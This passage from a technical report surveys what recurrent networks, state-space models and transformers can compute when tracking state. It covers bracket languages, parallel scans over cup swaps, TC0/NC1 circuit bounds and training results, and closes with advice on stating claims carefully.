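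The *GRU*, a simpler relative that people often treat as interchangeable with the LSTM, can't do this. Its rule is

h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) h̃_t,

which is a weighted average of the old value and a proposal between −1 and 1. The result can never leave that range, so at fixed precision it has only finitely many values.

State-space models can also count. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) set the factor that multiplies the old state to 1 and add +1 or −1 for each symbol. Their definition of finite precision, like that of Weiss and colleagues, limits the number of digits in the fractional part but lets the integer part grow. If both parts are limited, as on real hardware, the model can count only up to a bound.

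For Dyck-(k, D), Sarrof and colleagues built a state-space model with two layers. The first computes the nesting depth. The second stores the last bracket at each level, overwriting it when another appears there. In the prefix `([][()`, the last bracket is `(` at level 1, `[` at level 2 and `)` at level 3. Level 2 is the deepest level whose last bracket is an opening one, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. The model needs a number of values proportional to D log k, the same growth as in Hewitt and colleagues' construction. Hewitt and colleagues had proved that no recurrent network can do better by more than a constant factor.

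### Counting and matching in transformers

A transformer can count by attending equally to every position so far. If opening brackets have value +1 and closing brackets −1, the average after i symbols is d/i, where d is the nesting depth. For `([][()`, the average is 2/6. To distinguish d = 0 from d = 1, the transformer has to distinguish 0 from 1/i, so the precision has to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

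To find the last open bracket, the network must compare nesting depths at different positions. It can't do this with d/i directly, because the same depth d gives a different number at each position i. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) solves this with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector. The network's first layer turns d/i into a point on a circle at the angle arctan(d/(D + 2 − d)), which does not depend on i.

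In the second layer, each position gives every earlier position a score made of three parts:

- 20D² times the similarity of their points on the circle
- 2 if the earlier symbol is an opening bracket
- a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more recent positions

Points for different nesting depths have a similarity below 1 − 1/(10D²), so a wrong depth lowers the score by more than 2, which outweighs the bonus for an opening bracket. The most recent opening bracket at the current depth always gets the highest score. In `([][()`, where the depth is 2, that bracket is the second `[`. Two layers are enough for any D.

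Yao and colleagues also gave a construction for *hard attention*, in which each attention head reads a single position, so it can't average across positions. The construction removes matched pairs from the inside out. In `([()])`, the first layer matches the inner round brackets, the second the square brackets, and the third the outer round brackets. Nesting up to depth D takes D layers, plus one to check that no brackets are left over. Without a limit on nesting, no hard-attention transformer can recognise even Dyck-1. The two-layer design can handle unlimited nesting under extra assumptions, such as giving the network the input length, but Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this solution.

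*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* takes a third approach.

This 2026 paper uses C-RASP, a small programming language that models transformers by counting over prefixes. The paper's program counts the opening and closing brackets of each type at each nesting level, then looks for a prefix where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Three rounds of counting are enough for any number of bracket types k and any maximum depth D, though the number of counts grows with both. The paper also proves that unlimited nesting is hard in a model that limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of an input to the later part.

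### What happens beyond the training range

Weiss and colleagues trained small LSTMs and GRUs on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM used a recognisable counter and was correct up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one b too many. Its gate values were just short of their limits, so the counter's steps up and down were slightly unequal. For example, a network that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b is off by one after 100 of each. The GRU started making the same kind of mistake at n = 39, within its training range.

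Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on strings of up to 50 symbols and compared its results with those Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues published for transformers in 2020. A string counted as correct only if the network gave the right set of next symbols at every position. Of the Mamba models with one to three layers, the table shows the one that did best on strings of 51 to 100 symbols.

| Language | Network | Up to 50 symbols | 51–100 | 101–150 |
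|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | Transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck-1 | Mamba | 100% | 62.6% | 13.9% |
| aⁿbⁿ | Transformer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| aⁿbⁿ | Mamba | 100% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Dyck-(1, 3) | Transformer | 80.9% | 8.5% | not tested |
| Dyck-(1, 3) | Mamba | 100% | 100% | not tested |

On long strings, Mamba's counter reaches values it never took in training, whereas the transformer's average always stays between −1 and 1. When nesting is limited to three levels, Mamba's state stays within the range seen in training, and Mamba outperforms the transformer instead. The transformer probably fails because it must now distinguish a depth of 3 from a depth of 2. At position i, these depths give averages of 3/i and 2/i, and no fixed threshold separates them at every position, whereas a test for zero works at every position.

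The scoring makes the decline look steeper than it is. If errors were independent, a network that was right at 98.4% of positions would get only about 13% of 125-symbol strings entirely right.

Yao and colleagues used a more lenient score, the average accuracy on closing brackets. They trained transformers on Dyck-(8, 10) with strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings up to twice as long. All the networks with at least two layers were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On longer strings, only those given each position as a single number proportional to its place in the string stayed nearly perfect. The two standard ways of encoding positions failed because the longer strings included positions that were absent from training. Sarrof and colleagues repeated the test with a two-layer Mamba, which was also almost perfect on the longer strings.

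Small details of the input can matter as much as the architecture. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) found that a transformer failed completely on long Dyck-2 strings but reached 58.8% accuracy when each string began with a special start symbol. In Yao and colleagues' construction, the second layer attends to the start symbol when no bracket is open.

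All of these were small networks trained from scratch on a single language between 2018 and 2024, so the results are better evidence about the designs than about current language models. The results also depend on network size. When Yao and colleagues limited LSTMs to 50 hidden units, accuracy fell below 80% on languages with many bracket types and deep nesting, such as Dyck-(128, 15), even on strings of the lengths used in training. Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM construction would use 300 hidden units for that language.

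## Computing states in parallel with few layers

A transformer that tracked the ball by making one swap per layer would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps. But composition is associative, so a network can group the swaps into blocks and compose many blocks in parallel. It can then find the ball's position after every swap in far fewer rounds than there are swaps.

### A parallel scan on eight swaps

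This example uses the five swaps from the start of this report, 1–3, 2–5, 3–4, 5–1 and 4–2, followed by 1–2, 4–5 and 2–3. We can write any permutation of the cups as five digits, which give the new places of the cups that started at places 1 to 5, in order. The swap 1–3 is 32145, and the swap 2–5 is 15342.

To compose two permutations, we use each digit of the first to look up a digit of the second. The second digit of 32145 is 2, so we look up the second digit of 15342, which is 5. The two swaps together therefore move a cup from place 2 to place 5. Doing this for all five digits gives 35142.

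At the start, each position in the list holds only its own swap. In round 1, every position composes the permutation held one position earlier with its own. In round 2 it does the same with the permutation two positions earlier, and in round 3 with the one four positions earlier. A position with nothing that far back keeps its current permutation. Each round therefore joins neighbouring blocks of swaps and doubles the length of the longest block.

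| Position | Swap | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Ball's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 32145 | 32145 | 32145 | 32145 | 2 |
| 2 | 2–5 | 15342 | 35142 | 35142 | 35142 | 5 |
| 3 | 3–4 | 12435 | 15432 | 45132 | 45132 | 5 |
| 4 | 5–1 | 52341 | 52431 | 41532 | 41532 | 1 |
| 5 | 4–2 | 14325 | 54321 | 51234 | 21534 | 1 |
| 6 | 1–2 | 21345 | 24315 | 54132 | 12534 | 2 |
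| 7 | 4–5 | 12354 | 21354 | 45312 | 12435 | 2 |
| 8 | 2–3 | 13245 | 13254 | 35214 | 13425 | 3 |

After round 2, position 8 holds 35214, the combined effect of swaps 5 to 8, and position 4 holds the permutation for swaps 1 to 4. Round 3 composes the permutation at position 4 with the one at position 8, and the result covers all eight swaps. The ball started at place 2, so the second digit of each entry in the round 3 column gives the ball's place after that swap.

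Working through the list in order takes seven compositions, which must be done one after another. The scan takes 17 but finishes in three rounds.

Round 1 composes swaps 7 and 8 before the ball's position at swap 7 is known. This is possible because a composed update records where the ball would end up from each of its five possible positions, which requires storing five numbers instead of one. The updates don't have to be reversible, so a scan also works for assignments such as `x = 4`.

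### Shortcuts

Liu and colleagues define a *shortcut* to a semiautomaton as a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, that output the correct state after every symbol and whose depth grows more slowly than T. This definition allows some uninteresting solutions. A shallow network could memorise the answer to every input, but with ten possible swaps there are 10¹⁰⁰ lists of 100 swaps. A network could also process ten swaps per layer by memorising all 10¹⁰ blocks of ten. To exclude such solutions, Liu and colleagues look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T and with the numbers of states and symbols.

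"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite semiautomaton on sequences of length T with log₂ T layers, rounded up. A sequence of 100 swaps therefore needs seven layers. The proof constructs a transformer that composes the inputs' state maps in a parallel scan, with one round per layer. The vector at each position holds a composed map, stored as a list of where each state goes. In each layer, one attention head reads the map at its own position, and another reads the map from an earlier position. The second head looks back 1 position in the first layer, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. It can find the right position because the network represents positions as points on a circle, where moving a fixed distance in the text is a rotation by a fixed angle. A small network at each position then composes the two maps.

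The vectors need 2|Q| + 2 numbers, where |Q| is the number of states, or 12 numbers for one ball among five cups. The small network that composes the maps can look up each state separately, and its width grows only with the square of |Q|. A table of all pairs of maps on five states would need 5¹⁰ entries, almost ten million.

### Constant depth for solvable tasks

Attention can also average over all earlier positions, as it does when it counts brackets, and this makes some tasks possible with a depth that doesn't grow at all. Liu and colleagues' second theorem provides such a solution for every solvable semiautomaton, using the two kinds of part that the Krohn–Rhodes theorem supplies:

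- **A modular counter** takes one layer. The attention head averages the inputs so far, and the small network multiplies out the position to get the total, then finds its remainder. For the bits 1011, the average is 3/4 at position 4, so the total is 3 and the parity is odd.
- **A resettable memory** also takes one layer. The attention head puts nearly all its weight on the most recent position that wrote a value, and copies that value.

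Later layers can use what earlier layers computed, so the parts can form a cascade. For the light with a flip button and an off button, the first layer computes the parity of the flips at every position, and the second copies the parity from the last "off". The network can then compare the two to determine whether the light is on, without using the light's state one press earlier.

The theorem shows that depth can stop growing with sequence length, but the constant may be so large that a scan needs fewer layers at realistic lengths. The theorem's bound on depth grows as |Q|² log |Q|. For the 24 arrangements of four cups, that would be thousands of layers if the hidden constant factor were about one, while a scan of a million swaps takes 20. The bound on width grows much faster, since one of its terms has an exponent that is exponential in |Q|.

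The remainder calculation also requires more width as sequences get longer, because an ordinary small network has to store the remainder of every total it might receive. Liu and colleagues note that a periodic activation function, such as a sine, would remove this requirement.

Some tasks can be computed in far fewer layers than the general method uses. One is tracking the lift that stays put when told to go past the top or bottom floor, which Liu and colleagues call a gridworld. Their third theorem shows that two layers are enough, whatever the number of floors or moves. The first layer adds up the moves, with +1 for up and −1 for down, ignoring the ends of the shaft. The second finds the last time the lift was at an end, and the change in the total since then gives the current floor.

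Suppose a lift with four floors starts at floor 2, and the moves are up, up, up, down, down, up. The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2. The lift was last at the top after the third move, when the total was 3. The total is now 2, so the lift is one floor below the top. We can find the visits to the top without simulating the lift by looking for stretches in which the total climbs by three and ends at its highest value. The lift must be at the top at the end of any such stretch, whichever floor it was on at the beginning.

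The two-layer version needs an operation that takes the largest of several values. Without it, the small network inside a layer must get deeper or exponentially wider as floors are added.

### One set of weights for every length

In the transformer that carries out the scan, the rotation angles and the sharpness of the attention depend on T, so a network built for 100 swaps differs from one built for 1,000. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that this leaves open whether any single transformer could carry out the scan at every length. They also object that the construction relies on special position encodings and leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input in a standard transformer.

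They proved that a single set of weights is enough. Their network repeats the same eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (log₂ n rounded up) for an input of n symbols and ends with nine more layers. It can recognise any *regular language*, a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. Their proof still idealises attention by assuming that it puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, split equally if there is a tie.

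The network composes the updates in a tree. At each level, every second remaining position combines its block with the one to its left, and only these positions continue to the next level. On the eight swaps, this produces 35142, 52431, 24315 and 13254 at the first level, then 41532 and 35214, and finally 13425. These appear in the table above, in the rows for positions 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the number of swaps isn't a power of two, some blocks have no partner, and a marker at the end of the input composes them into the final product.

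When every level uses the same weights, the hard part is working out which positions remain. To do this, each position counts the remaining positions up to and including itself and checks whether the count is even. Merrill and Sabharwal's main technical step is proving that seven layers with fixed weights can divide such a count and find the remainder. On eight swaps, the tree makes seven compositions and the scan makes 17, but the tree gives the product only after the last swap.

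If each layer can have its own weights, the same method needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. A transformer with 32 layers can then handle any regular language up to length 64. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 in their introduction, which leaves out the rounding. With 80 layers, the maximum length is 262,144. A solution is guaranteed to exist up to these lengths, and better constructions could reach further.

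### What training finds

Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds shortcuts. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata to predict the state after every symbol in random sequences of 100 symbols. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise. They ran each combination of task and depth 20 times and measured the percentage of positions at which the network gave the correct state.

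| Task | Best run, 2 layers | Best run, 8 layers | Best run, 16 layers | Median run, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift with nine floors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 84.9 |
| Three cups (S3) | 27.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Four cups (S4) | 17.6 | 72.5 | 99.9 | 43.6 |
| Five cups, even permutations (A5) | 23.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Five cups, all permutations (S5) | 11.8 | 51.8 | 99.9 | 37.6 |

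On every task, the best run at some depth exceeded 99%, so gradient descent can find solutions with far fewer layers than steps. The gap between the best and median runs on parity shows that it doesn't find them reliably. The score is an average over positions, so a network that was right for the first 50 positions and guessed from then on would score close to 51.8%, even though it rarely gave a correct final arrangement. A scan with too few rounds fails in this way, because after k rounds only the first 2ᵏ positions have their final answers.

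The number of layers needed doesn't closely follow whether the group is solvable. A5 is not solvable and S4 is, yet the best A5 network was almost perfect with seven layers, while S4 needed 13 layers to pass 99%. Liu and colleagues likewise found A5 easier to learn than its 12-element subgroup A4, and suggested that larger groups may be easier because each label carries more information. The inputs also differed, with only three different permutations in the A5 sequences and eight in the S4 sequences. Sequences of 100 steps are too short to distinguish logarithmic growth in depth from constant depth, since log₂ 100 is less than seven.

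Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment varied the length instead. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A5 sequences of up to 1,024 permutations and recorded the last position at which accuracy was at least 95%. For the best run at each depth, the relationship was close to a straight line:

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

Each doubling of the length took about five more layers. On the line, six layers correspond to about 23 permutations and 24 layers to about 313. Increasing the width helped much less. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven permutations.

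On this line, a sequence of 100 permutations needs 16 layers, but Liu and colleagues' best A5 network handled that length with seven. This may be partly because their sequences used a smaller set of permutations. The evidence therefore supports the logarithmic growth more strongly than the number of layers for any given length.

These results don't establish that the networks carry out the constructions in the proofs, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that they do. But the researchers did find a partial match on the lift task. In a four-layer network, one head in the first layer spread its attention evenly, which is what adding up the moves requires. Heads in the last layer attended to the most recent visits to the top or bottom floor and not to anything earlier.

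Other experiments weakened the training signal. When the labels gave only one item's place in the permutation, the best of 25 runs still reached 99.6% accuracy on S5 sequences of length 40. When the labels gave the full state but only at randomly chosen positions in the sequence, S5 accuracy fell as the labels became rarer, while an LSTM trained on the same labels remained accurate.

### Longer and shifted inputs

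The shortcuts that transformers learned in training were fragile. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of 40 random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and then tested them on sequences of the same length with different proportions of 1s. Accuracy dropped sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, whereas an LSTM made no errors.

A network that counts the 1s and then computes the remainder would fail in this way. Forty fair coin tosses give 36 or more heads about once in 11 million attempts. Liu and colleagues trained on at most five million sequences per task, so the training data probably included no full sequence with such a total, and nothing in training would have determined whether the networks treated 36 as odd or even. When they sorted the test sequences by the number of 1s, accuracy was worse for totals that were rarer in training.

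Transformers trained on sequences of 40 symbols also lost accuracy quickly on longer inputs, both on parity and on brackets nested up to four deep, while the LSTM stayed perfect up to 128 symbols, the longest length tested. The transformers failed partly because the longer inputs contained positions that were absent from training. Adding a random offset to the position numbers during training helped considerably, but the transformers still didn't match the LSTM.

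Liu and colleagues matched the LSTM's accuracy on longer and shifted inputs by replacing the shortcut with step-by-step computation. They interleaved the states with the inputs, so that the network output each state and could use it to predict the next. With this written record, called a scratchpad, the network only has to apply one update to the previous state. The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer inputs, because the network could ignore it and still compute each state from the whole list of inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore also biased attention towards nearby positions, which hold the latest state and input. The combination needs one serial step per symbol, so it loses the shortcut's speed.

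### Whether a shortcut tracks the state

An exact shortcut gives the correct state after every symbol, so no test of its answers can distinguish it from a step-by-step simulation, though its internal computation may be quite different. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* reports signs of one such shortcut, a scan, in trained language models. It describes the scan as encoding maps from initial to final states instead of the states themselves.

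An exact shortcut counts as tracking the state, because the state is defined by what a correct predictor must be able to answer, regardless of the order in which the predictor works out its answers. It would not count under a stricter definition that required the predictor to hold the state at each moment and update it.

The intermediate values matter more when a network has only partly learned the shortcut. Sequences with two 1s and with 36 1s have the same parity, so an exact two-state machine is in the same state after either one, and if it continues one correctly, it also continues the other correctly. A network that computes the total first represents the two sequences differently, so it can be right about one and wrong about the other, and it needs training data for each.

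This problem affects a scan of the five cups less, because the intermediate values to learn are the same 120 permutations however long the list is. Longer lists still require more rounds and joining blocks that are farther apart. Liu and colleagues suggest that constructions of this kind may help find shortcuts that still work when the inputs change, but they leave that to future work.

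## What fixed depth rules out, and what follows for language models

A scan needs more rounds as the list of swaps gets longer, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This doesn't prove that a given transformer fails on long lists, because there might be a way to track five cups at constant depth, as there is for three. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) gave a strong reason to doubt that such a method exists in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, where they proved that constant-depth circuits with counting gates can simulate any transformer whose numbers have limited precision.

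### Turning a transformer into a circuit

The proof assumes *log precision*, which means that each vector in the network uses at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input and c is a constant. That is enough to store a few positions in the text, but not the whole input. The proof needs some limit of this kind because earlier work showed that transformers with unlimited precision can carry out any computation a computer can.

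A circuit can replace any calculation on a single vector with a lookup table. A vector of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values. One AND gate per value checks whether the vector has that value, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates on the inputs, the circuit has depth three, however complicated the calculation is. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 20 bits, the table has about a million entries.

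A lookup table also works for the score that one position gives another, because the score depends on only two vectors. But the output of attention at position i depends on the whole input:

a_i = Σ_j (s(h_i, h_j) / Z_i) h_j, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j)

Here h_j is the vector at position j, and s(h_i, h_j) is its score from position i. Each of the n terms is a small lookup, but a table covering all their combinations would be exponentially large in n.

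The circuit needs counting gates to add the terms. Suppose the terms are n whole numbers from 0 to nᶜ, written in binary. A counting gate outputs 1 if at least T of its input wires carry a 1. If we connect each digit worth 2ᵏ to the gate with 2ᵏ wires, the gate tests whether the sum is at least T. The sum can't exceed n × nᶜ, so a polynomial number of gates can test every possible T at once, and the largest T that passes is the sum. Floating-point numbers also need aligning and rounding, which constant-depth circuits can do.

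Merrill and Sabharwal then add up the depths. Write d⊕ for the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers.

| Part of one layer | Circuit depth |
|---|---|
| Scores for all pairs of positions | 3 |
| The total Z_i for each position | d⊕ |
| The weighted vectors | 3 |
| Their sums | d⊕ |
| The small network at each position | 3 |

Turning the tokens and their positions into vectors takes another three levels, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

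3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

The input length n doesn't appear in this formula. With 32 layers, the depth is 291 + 64d⊕ whether the list has ten swaps or ten million. Longer lists only make the circuit wider, so the transformer is in TC0.

If a log-precision transformer could track five cups at every length, so could TC0 circuits, and by Barrington's theorem TC0 would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, every log-precision transformer gives a wrong answer on some list. It must fail at infinitely many lengths, because a circuit family could store the corrected answers for any finite number of lengths.

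These failures also can't all be confined to a few unusual words, because random S5 words are about as hard as the hardest ones. A constant-depth circuit can convert any word into many random ones, recover an answer for the original from each, and take the most common answer. So if a transformer were correct on 90% of random words at every length, TC0 would again equal NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a *uniform* version, in which a program with memory proportional to log n can write out the circuit for each input length n. Without this condition, a circuit family can have unrelated answers built in for each length, and some families solve problems that no program can. Under the weaker assumption that uniform TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, the uniform version also implies that no log-precision transformer can solve systems of linear equations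 of every size.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Transformers with hard attention, where each head copies from the single highest-scoring position, provably can't track even two cups. The circuit can compare all pairs of scores in parallel and copy the vector with the highest one, without adding anything. This takes only AND, OR and NOT gates, so the network is in AC0, as Hahn showed in 2020 and Hao and colleagues in 2022. Parity is outside AC0, and so is the two-cup game if the list can include steps that change nothing.

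Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on ordinary attention with several layers. It applies to decoder-only transformers, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. The prompt contains L functions written out as tables, then a starting value and a list of further inputs w. The task is to apply the functions in turn:

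i₁ = z₁(z₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_{L−1}, i_{L−1})

The tables appear in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. When the network processes that table, it can't yet see which entry will matter. Later positions must fetch the entry, and they can do so only after working out the previous value. Chen and colleagues proved that L layers can't solve the task if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

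where H is the number of heads, d the dimension of each head and p the number of bits per number. With L + 1 layers, a very small network can solve it.

The theorem shows that an extra layer can make a very large difference, but it doesn't apply to models of realistic size. A network with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers has H × d × p = 65,536. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 65,536²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

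The theorem also doesn't apply to the five cups. A swap is a table with only five entries, so a network can compose neighbouring swaps before computing where the ball is. The tables in the theorem grow with the prompt, and a composed table would not fit into a small vector. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a similar result for one layer, with the similar restriction that the functions must have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. The paper also gives anecdotal examples of language models making mistakes on much smaller compositions, which its theorem can't explain.

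Chen and colleagues' proof relies on earlier positions being unable to attend to later ones. Encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, need only about log L layers for the same task. Proving a comparable limit for encoders would require a breakthrough in circuit theory, so many limits on transformers are likely to rest on unproven assumptions for some time.

### What each kind of attention can track

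Many transformers are much less powerful than the TC0 upper bound allows. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* combines earlier results with new proofs to place several idealised transformers in its four levels of state tracking. *Averaging hard attention* gives equal weight to all the positions that tie for the highest score, which lets the network count. In *mixed precision*, values have a fixed number of bits except inside the attention sums.

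| Attention | Precision | Tasks it can solve at every length | Does the upper limit assume TC0 ≠ NC1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Fixed | Exactly the write-once tasks | No |
| Softmax | Mixed | Some aperiodic tasks, but not all | No |
| Softmax | Log | At most the solvable tasks | Yes |
| Averaging hard | Log | Exactly the solvable tasks | Yes |

Softmax, the standard way of turning scores into weights, can't implement a resettable memory that works at every input length when it is computed in mixed precision. If it could, it could also implement cascades of such memories, which cover every aperiodic task, including some it can't do. In theory, then, it can't always track a variable that a program overwrites.

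Averaging hard attention at log precision can implement every part that solvable tasks need. The method resembles Liu and colleagues' shortcuts for counters and memories, but it uses the same weights for every input length. A memory takes one layer and a counter takes eight, so a cascade of k parts, r of which are counters, takes k + 7r layers.

Tracking four cups takes four counters, three modulo 2 and one modulo 3, for a total of 4 + 28 = 32 layers. An idealised transformer with 32 layers and a single set of weights can therefore track four cups through a list of any length. If TC0 differs from NC1, no fixed number of layers is enough to track five cups.

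Real models use softmax, and it is still unknown whether log-precision softmax with one set of weights can solve all the solvable tasks. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that softmax can imitate averaging hard attention exactly if the network's attention sharpens as the input gets longer, which requires different settings for different lengths.

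### How much depends on the arithmetic

The first row of the table depends on how the hardware rounds. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. If every position gets a weight of 1, the running total of the weights stops growing after 2,048 positions.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, worked out how this affects state tracking. Attention divides a weighted sum of vectors by the total weight. A new weight that is too small to change the total may still change the weighted sum. Once the total has stopped growing, some tokens can set the weighted sum to one of two values regardless of its previous value, so the sum can act as a resettable memory. This lets fixed-precision softmax attention handle more than the write-once tasks. If the arithmetic ignores any token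 whose weight doesn't change the total, attention can handle only the write-once tasks.

These results also assume that the hardware adds the terms from left to right, and adding them from right to left leads to a mirror-image class of tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also notes that if numbers wrapped around to zero when they grew too large, as a car's odometer does, they would act as modular counters and make some periodic tasks possible.

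With ordinary rounding, however, fixed precision rules out parity at any depth. If the same block of tokens repeats forever, the total weight eventually stops changing, because it can only grow and fixed precision allows only finitely many values. From then on, adding a term and rounding never reverses the order of two possible values of the weighted sum. Repetition therefore can't produce a cycle, as with the lift that stays put at the top and bottom floors, so the network can't count modulo 2. Adding layers doesn't help, because a cascade of aperiodic layers is also aperiodic.

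This argument covers transformers without position encodings. Position encodings can give the same token different effects at different positions, so the token no longer corresponds to a single update. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) gave an earlier result for a different task. It showed that fixed-precision encoders can't recognise strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, although TC0 circuits can.

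### What padding tokens add

An attention head compares pairs of positions, so it makes about a million comparisons on 1,000 tokens. A TC0 circuit may need more gates than that, for example one for each of the billion triples of positions. *Padding* appends blank tokens to the input, which gives the network extra vectors to work with while it still processes everything in one pass.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a polynomial number of padding tokens is enough for transformers with averaging hard attention to solve every problem in uniform TC0. For an input of length n, a formula that refers to k positions at once has nᵏ combinations to check, and the transformer assigns one padding token to each. The padding doesn't add depth, so the transformer stays within TC0.

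Padding therefore helps with five cups only if TC0 equals NC1. This result is hard to prove without the conjecture that the two classes differ. Padded transformers can do exactly what uniform TC0 circuits can, so an unconditional proof that they can't track five cups would also prove that uniform TC0 is smaller than NC1.

Svete and colleagues found that neither the type of attention nor the width of the vectors affects what an idealised transformer with padding can compute, provided that each vector has at least about log n bits. Fixed precision gives AC0 and log precision gives TC0, and increasing the precision further doesn't let the transformer compute anything more. A padded transformer with fixed precision still can't track two cups at every length.

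No fixed set of instructions can take a single pass beyond TC0 either, because instructions are also part of the input. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit written out in its prompt, so a suitable prompt can supply a TC0 algorithm that the model lacks.

### From the theorem to language models

The TC0 bound applies to networks that must answer correctly for every list, at every length, in a single *forward pass* (one run through the layers, with no intermediate output). A language model has a maximum input length, so it only has to be correct up to that length. If a model accepts a million tokens and each swap takes eight, it can read 125,000 swaps, and a scan of that many takes 17 rounds. A model with a few dozen layers could therefore, in principle, be right about every list it can read, even if TC0 differs from NC1.

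How long a list a given number of layers can handle is much less certain. Here are three estimates for 32 layers:

| Basis of the estimate | Longest list |
|---|---|
| One round of a scan per layer, with weights built for that length | About 4.3 billion updates |
| The line fitted to trained transformers on A5 | About 1,000 permutations |
| The proven construction for every regular language | 64 symbols |

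The estimate from trained networks extends the fitted line beyond the data. The TC0 bound doesn't imply any of the three as a limit, because it doesn't give a length at which a particular network must fail.

The abstract of "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" comes close to saying that language models can't track state. It calls common state-space models "provably unable" to track entities in a long narrative, and likens their limits to those of transformers. Merrill and colleagues explain in the body that the depth would have to grow with the length of the input. Without that qualification, readers may think the models fail on every long story, when the claim is that a model of fixed depth can't handle all lengths.

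The tasks also differ too much for such a general claim. Idealised transformers can track four cups at every length, and stories that name each object as it moves don't require five-cup tracking. Even the theoretical limits on fixed-precision transformers are poor predictors of performance on texts of ordinary length. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, the 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 reached about 90% accuracy on variables that get overwritten, although under the strictest definition of fixed precision such a network can't solve that task at every length.

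When language models fail at state tracking, the cause is often something other than the TC0 bound. On StateBench's tasks with swaps, the same model scored no better than chance even on the shortest lists, with only about ten assignments. Lee's 27-billion-parameter model was almost always wrong after only two rearrangements when it had to answer immediately. Composing two permutations takes one round of a scan, so both models had enough layers to do it. They may not have learned the method, or they may have failed to turn the wording into updates.

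Smaller networks trained directly on StateBench show the same gap. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments, didn't fully learn the swap tasks even at those lengths. They also made mistakes on write-once tasks with long enough lists, although even fixed-precision softmax can express a solution that works at every length.

A right answer does not prove that the model simulated the events step by step. For long lists, the network's limited depth is evidence that it did not. Suppose a 32-layer model gives the right answer after 1,000 random swaps of five cups in a single forward pass. At one swap per layer, it could have followed only 32 of them, so it must have combined swaps in some other way, such as a scan. If a story names the object in every move, the model may only have found the last mention.

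Right answers are still informative if the task leaves no easy way to guess. A predictor that misses even a few random swaps does close to chance, so near-perfect accuracy on long random lists shows that the network combines the effects of almost all the swaps. It doesn't show in what order the network combines them, or whether any of its vectors holds the ball's position after each swap.

High accuracy at moderate lengths is also weak evidence about the conjecture. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested training a transformer on a problem that researchers believe to be outside TC0. If it generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. But a 16-layer network could in principle scan 65,536 permutations, so perfect scores on S5 at lengths of a few hundred would be no evidence against the conjecture.

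### How to state a defensible claim

A claim about state tracking should name the task, the lengths it covers and the computation the model may use. An impossibility claim also needs its assumptions. For example:

If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can correctly locate the ball in a single forward pass for every sequence of swaps of five cups, regardless of length.

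A claim about a particular model needs a measured accuracy and a description of the test. A hypothetical example is:

The model was tested on 1,000 random lists of 60 swaps among five cups, written in sentences that named only the cups' places. In a single forward pass, it correctly gave the ball's place for 98% of the lists.

The number of cups determines the algebra of the task, and random lists prevent the model from relying on typical stories. Because the lists name only the places, the last mention of the ball doesn't give the answer. The claim is about lists of 60 swaps and doesn't cover lists of 600. Determining whether the model "tracks the world internally" would still require evidence about its activations.

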